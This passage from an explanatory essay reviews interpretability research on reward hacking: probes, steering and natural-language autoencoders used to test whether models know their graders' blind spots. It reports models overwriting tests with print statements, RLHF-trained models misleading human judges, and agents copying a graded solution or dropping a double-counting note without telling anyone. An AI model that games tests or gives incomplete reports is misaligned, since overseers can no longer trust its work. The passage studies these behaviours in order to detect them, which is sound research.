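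A probe can find a concept that has no effect on what the network does. Suppose the coding model's activations contain two numbers that are each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 when the model predicts an empty-list test, and the second is 1 when the request calls for careful code. If whether the model writes the check depends only on the second number, a probe can still read the prediction perfectly, even though the prediction never changes the code. Similarly, Leela's chess network computed winning moves that it didn't play.

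Steering can test whether a concept has an effect. The investigator adds or subtracts a multiple of the concept's direction in the activations while the model writes, and sees whether the output changes. In this example, changing only the first number would leave the code unchanged, correctly showing that the model's expectation about the tests had no effect. But sentences about thorough tests may also sound more careful, so the measured direction could be (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). Subtracting it would also change the second number, which would remove the check. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that the expectation had mattered.

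Subtraction can also put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. If the first number is already 0, subtracting 1 makes it −1, and nobody knows how that will affect later layers. A gentler method removes only as much of the direction as the activations contain.

### Early attempts to read the training signal

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate from a model's activations what feedback it had learned from. In one task, they trained small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. To calculate the reward, a program added up the ratings of the words in a text, using a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. It then divided the total by five and limited the result to between −10 and +10, so the researchers knew exactly what the evaluator rewarded.

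The researchers took the activations for sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features that people can often interpret. They measured how far the positive and negative words moved the result from the neutral one, and trained a probe to predict that distance, with a minus sign for negative words. They could then compare the probe's predictions with the real reward. If the list rated "precious" as positive but the probe predicted a negative signal, the model might have learned something different from what its evaluator rewarded.

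This method looks for places where a model's learned preferences and its evaluator's scores differ, but it can't show that the model represents an evaluator. A model that represented only how pleasant words are would give the same readings, because the reward was a measure of pleasantness. Similarly, a probe might predict the coding model's test scores just from whether a function is short and familiar.

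Showing that the model knows about a blind spot requires more evidence. The investigator could train one probe to detect whether the tests will accept a function and another to detect whether the function works on every input. Both probes would have to be right about functions that crash only on empty lists. The investigator would still have to show that the difference between the two readings affects what the model writes.

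### Persuasive errors with no sign of intent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a case much closer to the empty-list bug. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of. People with limited time judged answers that models gave before and after this training. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at getting the answers right. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on reading-comprehension questions and 18% on programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote.

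Wen and colleagues then tried a kind of probe that could detect deception in models that researchers had deliberately trained to mislead. It did not work on the misleading answers that ordinary training had produced.

Selection could explain both results. If judges approve of persuasive wrong answers, training makes such answers more common whether or not the model represents the judges' weaknesses. With selection alone, there would be no intended deception for a probe to detect. But the probe was trained to recognize deception in models built to deceive. A model that had picked up its judges' weaknesses through ordinary feedback might represent them differently, without intending to deceive anyone. The probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the models lacked such knowledge. Since then, researchers have looked for other concepts that might accompany an exploit, including shortcuts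 and graders.

### A direction for shortcuts

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gave two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters a set of programming problems and permission to rewrite the function that ran the tests. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. At first, both models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own code failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, mostly without success. Later they began replacing the tests with statements that only printed a message, and soon did so in most of their outputs.

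The models returned to hacking sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each update. Selection would produce this result, because an exploit gains probability faster when the alternatives earn little reward. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work may also have improved the models' understanding of what would pass. The training curves can be explained without that improvement, since a few successful print statements among thousands of attempts would be enough for hacking to start taking over.

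To see what the models represented while hacking, Wu and Tang built directions for three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving, and being aware of evaluation. For each, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming, using 60 to build the direction and 20 to check it. Each direction classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

Only the shortcut direction followed hacking closely. It scored 97 at separating hacking attempts from others, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Control directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57. As hacking spread, the deception score rose modestly, while the evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in one model and stayed almost flat in the other. Wu and Tang concluded that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and less as a deliberate or evaluator-aware strategy.

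This conclusion depends a lot on what the sentences said. In the example pairs that Wu and Tang print for the shortcut concept, both sentences mention a metric, a survey or an evaluator. One pair describes an evaluator that checks for certain keywords. The first sentence describes a plan to exploit this blind spot by including the keywords whatever the answer contains, and the second describes a plan to write an answer that is actually safe. The evaluation-awareness sentences are about performing for an observer, which a model can do without knowing anything about the observer's mistakes. A belief about the evaluator could produce a strong shortcut signal, but so could a simple preference for the easy route.

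The shortcut concept was also in the models before they learned to hack. When Wu and Tang rebuilt each direction from the trained models, its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 (1 means the directions are identical). Training barely changed the concept, though it did change how strongly the models' attempts activated it.

They also tried to reduce hacking in several ways during training. The table shows how often the trained models hacked new problems when they could still edit the tests.

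| Change to training | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Remove the shortcut direction while the model generates attempts | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalize attempts that an AI judge considers hacking | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Discount the reward of attempts with high shortcut scores | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Removing the direction reduced hacking by about a quarter in one model and a third in the other, so the direction, or something that overlaps with it, probably contributed to the hacking. Wu and Tang think most of the hacking remained because the weights could still change during training in ways that bypassed the blocked direction. The models may have learned to hack without representing a shortcut, or they may have represented it in a form that the direction didn't capture.

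#### Detecting the act without its cause

A probe can detect hacking almost perfectly without showing whether the model has any belief about its evaluator. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by an 8-billion-parameter model. They used prompts that encouraged shortcuts, because the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt. They labeled each attempt by whether its final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded answer, even if the shortcut failed. Probes trained on these labels, combined with simple features of the files, scored 0.997 out of 1 at telling shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem.

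The labels describe what the model did. A probe trained on them may detect the activity of writing a fake test, which could look much the same whether it came from a habit or a plan. Likewise, a probe trained to predict when the coding model will leave out the empty-list check could be right every time without helping to explain the omission.

Jiang and colleagues also used the probes as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probes remained accurate as the model changed. But a probe used this way becomes part of the evaluator, so training can favor cheating that the probe misses, just as penalizing written reasoning can favor hacks that don't appear in the reasoning. If that happened, investigators could no longer use the probe to explain the cheating.

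### Putting activations into words

A probe finds only the concepts an investigator thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is more open-ended. It is trained to compress a model's activations into a short description in ordinary language, then rebuild the activations from that description. Investigators use the compressing part, called the activation verbalizer, to describe the activations at one token.

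Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes an example of an agent working on a coding task. The project's saved history happened to contain the finished solution, and the task didn't forbid looking at it. In its written reasoning, the agent recognized that the task was graded and decided to match the solution, calling this ordinary engineering. At that point the NLA produced the description "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The agent's final report didn't mention the solution it had copied.

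The written reasoning already showed that the agent knew about the grading. The NLA added the suggestion that the justification was partly for show. But an NLA can invent details, as any language model can. Anthropic warns that a description by itself shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

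Anthropic used NLAs to study how often this kind of awareness appeared during training. The study covered an earlier version of Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the released model, so its results may not apply to that model. The researchers split coding environments into two groups by the risk that a model would raise its reward by exploiting an AI grader. The high-risk environments rewarded aspects of behavior that another model judged.

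The researchers picked 50 random tokens that the model had written in each episode (one attempt at a task) and ran the NLA on the activations at each token. A Claude model checked the descriptions for signs of grader awareness. In a second pass, Claude read the suspicious descriptions and the text around them, along with a summary of the environment and the episode. It then decided whether the episode showed awareness that the model had not put into words, and classified that awareness as passive or exploitative. Awareness is passive, or "nominal" in Anthropic's term, when the model only recognizes that a grader exists, and exploitative when the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

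Most of the awareness was passive. Passive and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind appeared almost nowhere else. Anthropic presents the rates only in charts. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card, reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of episodes in the high-risk environments, including 6% with the exploitative kind, but a company blog is a weak source.

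#### How far to trust the readings

Small error rates matter when a method checks 50 tokens per episode. In a similar but more preliminary analysis, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports grader awareness in around 5% of training episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. If the NLA and the classifier together raised a false alarm on one token in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tokens would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, which would account for the whole figure.

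Based on other early experiments, Anthropic has some confidence that these readings are not merely inventions, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. It also thinks 5% could be too low, because 50 tokens are a small part of a long episode. If grader awareness is present at 1% of an episode's tokens, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. Awareness that seemed exploitative appeared in 0.5% of all episodes, but that figure includes prompts that mentioned grading, where thinking about the grader may be harmless.

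False alarms at a constant rate can't explain the later finding for Mythos 5, since they would affect high-risk and low-risk environments equally. But the NLA might falsely suggest a grader more often when a task involves style or conduct. To check, Anthropic built probes from pairs of phrases. One phrase stated only that the assistant was writing code, and the other added, for example, that an AI judge would grade its style. The probes gave higher readings in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, for the episodes that the NLA had flagged. The second comparison is more useful because it holds the type of environment fixed, although the probes and the NLA read the same activations and could share some errors.

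Anthropic also tried a third method, sparse autoencoders, but couldn't measure grader awareness with it. The researchers suspect either that their autoencoders had no suitable features or that their way of interpreting the features was inadequate, perhaps because awareness of a grader combines several simpler ideas. If Anthropic had used only this method, it might have concluded that the model had no grader awareness. Likewise, an investigator who finds no sign of the missing test inside the coding model may have used a method that can't detect it.

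The same model card gives another reason for caution. Anthropic measured a related concept, awareness of being in a safety evaluation, using probes, NLAs and direct questions to the model. The results agreed only weakly, possibly because each method captures a different part of the concept or because some are unreliable.

#### Growth over training

In the high-risk environments, both passive and exploitative awareness increased over training, passive awareness more so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the NLA did. It looked for references to guidelines or instructions that didn't exist in the task, a rough substitute for grader awareness.

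As with the growth of written reasoning about oversight in o3, the awareness may have helped the model earn reward, or it may only have accompanied success. Only a test that changes the awareness itself can distinguish these possibilities.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the awareness

Anthropic ran such a test by steering the model away from grader awareness in a random sample of the high-risk environments. The researchers built three steering directions by contrasting a plain phrase about writing code with phrases about being graded in training, exploiting an AI judge, and using a style that exploits one. They kept the steering weak enough that output quality hardly suffered. They also built a control direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

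They measured three habits in how the model presented its work to the user:

- describing minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions

Steering against grader awareness made all three less common. It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behavior, most of all with the most specific direction, the one about using a style to exploit a judge. The researchers did not quantify other effects, but they found that steering mainly changed the presentation of the solutions, while their content and the approach to the problem changed little.

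This is better evidence of an evaluator belief than any reading of activations, because the researchers changed something inside the network and the behavior changed with it. A fixed habit with no connection to grading would not easily explain the result. But a direction built from a sentence about style may also suppress style directly, like the direction (1, 1) in the earlier example. We can't rule this out from the fall in reward, because the three habits appear to be part of what the graders rewarded, so removing them by any means would probably have lowered it.

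Steering can also change behavior for reasons unrelated to the concept. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.8 against awareness of being evaluated, misaligned behavior increased. Steering along arbitrary control directions also increased it, though usually by less. The steering was strong enough to damage the model's output, and the researchers excluded one control from part of the analysis because the damage was so severe. The weaker steering in the Mythos 5 study reduces this problem.

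Even if the steering affected only grader awareness, the result could come from a triggered habit. The model might represent "I am being graded" and respond with a stock announcement about following instructions, without representing what the grader rewards. Charles Ofria's digital organisms responded to their test environment in much the same way. To distinguish a trigger from a belief about what earns reward, researchers could steer the model towards "graded only on correctness" in some episodes and "graded only on style" in others. A trigger would produce the announcements in both cases, while a model that used a belief about the grader would make more of them in the style episodes.

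#### Prompts that look like real use

Anthropic also found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff using the model for coding, so something about the training environments was causing it. To find out what, the researchers rewrote the user's messages in some training prompts to make them more realistic and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in real use.

The three habits became less common and the reward fell, as they had under steering, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blocking all grader awareness cuts one habit from 40% of answers to 30%, while realistic prompts cut it to 20% but reduce awareness by only a fifth. If the effect of awareness is proportional, the drop in awareness explains 2 of the 20 percentage points, and other features of the prompt explain the remaining 18. For instance, the model may have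 learned to announce its good conduct whenever a request is worded like a training task. The prompt's wording would trigger that habit, which could exist alongside a belief about the evaluator that affects the same sentences.

Anthropic worried that behavior rewarded in training might not carry over to real use if it depends on the model expecting a grade. The results give this some support, although the habits in question were superficial and not obviously desirable. Anthropic also worried that grader awareness might teach a model to exploit the criteria for success more generally. It found no serious increase in misaligned behavior when it suppressed the awareness, but it has no direct evidence on this second worry. It suggests testing this directly by steering a model towards grader awareness and seeing whether it exploits its tasks more often.

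The habits that steering changed are very different from the empty-list bug. They concern how the model describes its work to an AI grader that judges behavior, while the coding model faces fixed tests that don't evaluate its explanations. Exploitative awareness was almost absent in the low-risk environments. If the coding model's training resembles those environments more closely, that near-absence is modest evidence that its bug comes from a habit.

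### Readings about what a grader will miss

A model can know that a grader exists without knowing what mistakes the grader makes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, offers some evidence about knowledge of those mistakes. An AI investigator used an NLA to examine transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. It repeatedly found that the model internally treated its task as having a grader or a hidden test to satisfy. In some of the NLA's descriptions, the model's choices were justified by what the grader would or wouldn't check.

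In one case, the model was auditing expenses under instructions that didn't mention grading. It noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count the receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At those tokens, the NLA produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The model then reported the double-counted total without the note.

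This is much closer to knowledge of a blind spot than the passive awareness in most Mythos 5 episodes. The model recognized the double counting, so it had a standard of correctness. If the NLA's descriptions are accurate, the model also predicted that the grader would let the error pass. Its instructions didn't mention a grader, so it must have supplied the idea itself, perhaps from its training or from general knowledge about how people grade such tasks.

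But the case doesn't show that the prediction was true, because nobody established what a grader would have accepted. It also doesn't show that the prediction caused the omission. The model may have just forgotten the note, which could happen in a long audit even without any thought of a grader. Anthropic doesn't report how often such cases occur, and transcripts already flagged as concerning can't be used to estimate how often they occur in ordinary work.

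An investigator could test for a causal link by restarting the model many times from just before the decision and steering against the idea of a lenient grader in half the runs. If the note appeared in 20% of the ordinary runs and 60% of the steered ones, that idea was probably affecting the report. The investigator would also need to try steering toward general carefulness. If that restored the note just as often in runs where the reading about the grader stayed the same, the omission might have had little to do with the grader.

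The same test would work on the coding model at the point where it either writes the empty-list check or leaves it out. The investigator would derive the direction from descriptions of tests that skip empty lists and tests that include them, with the same user request in both. As a control, the investigator could use a matching direction for tests of negative numbers. If the model has a belief about this particular gap, steering with the first direction should affect the empty-list check much more than steering with the second. If both directions bring the check back equally often, the steering has probably just made the model more careful.
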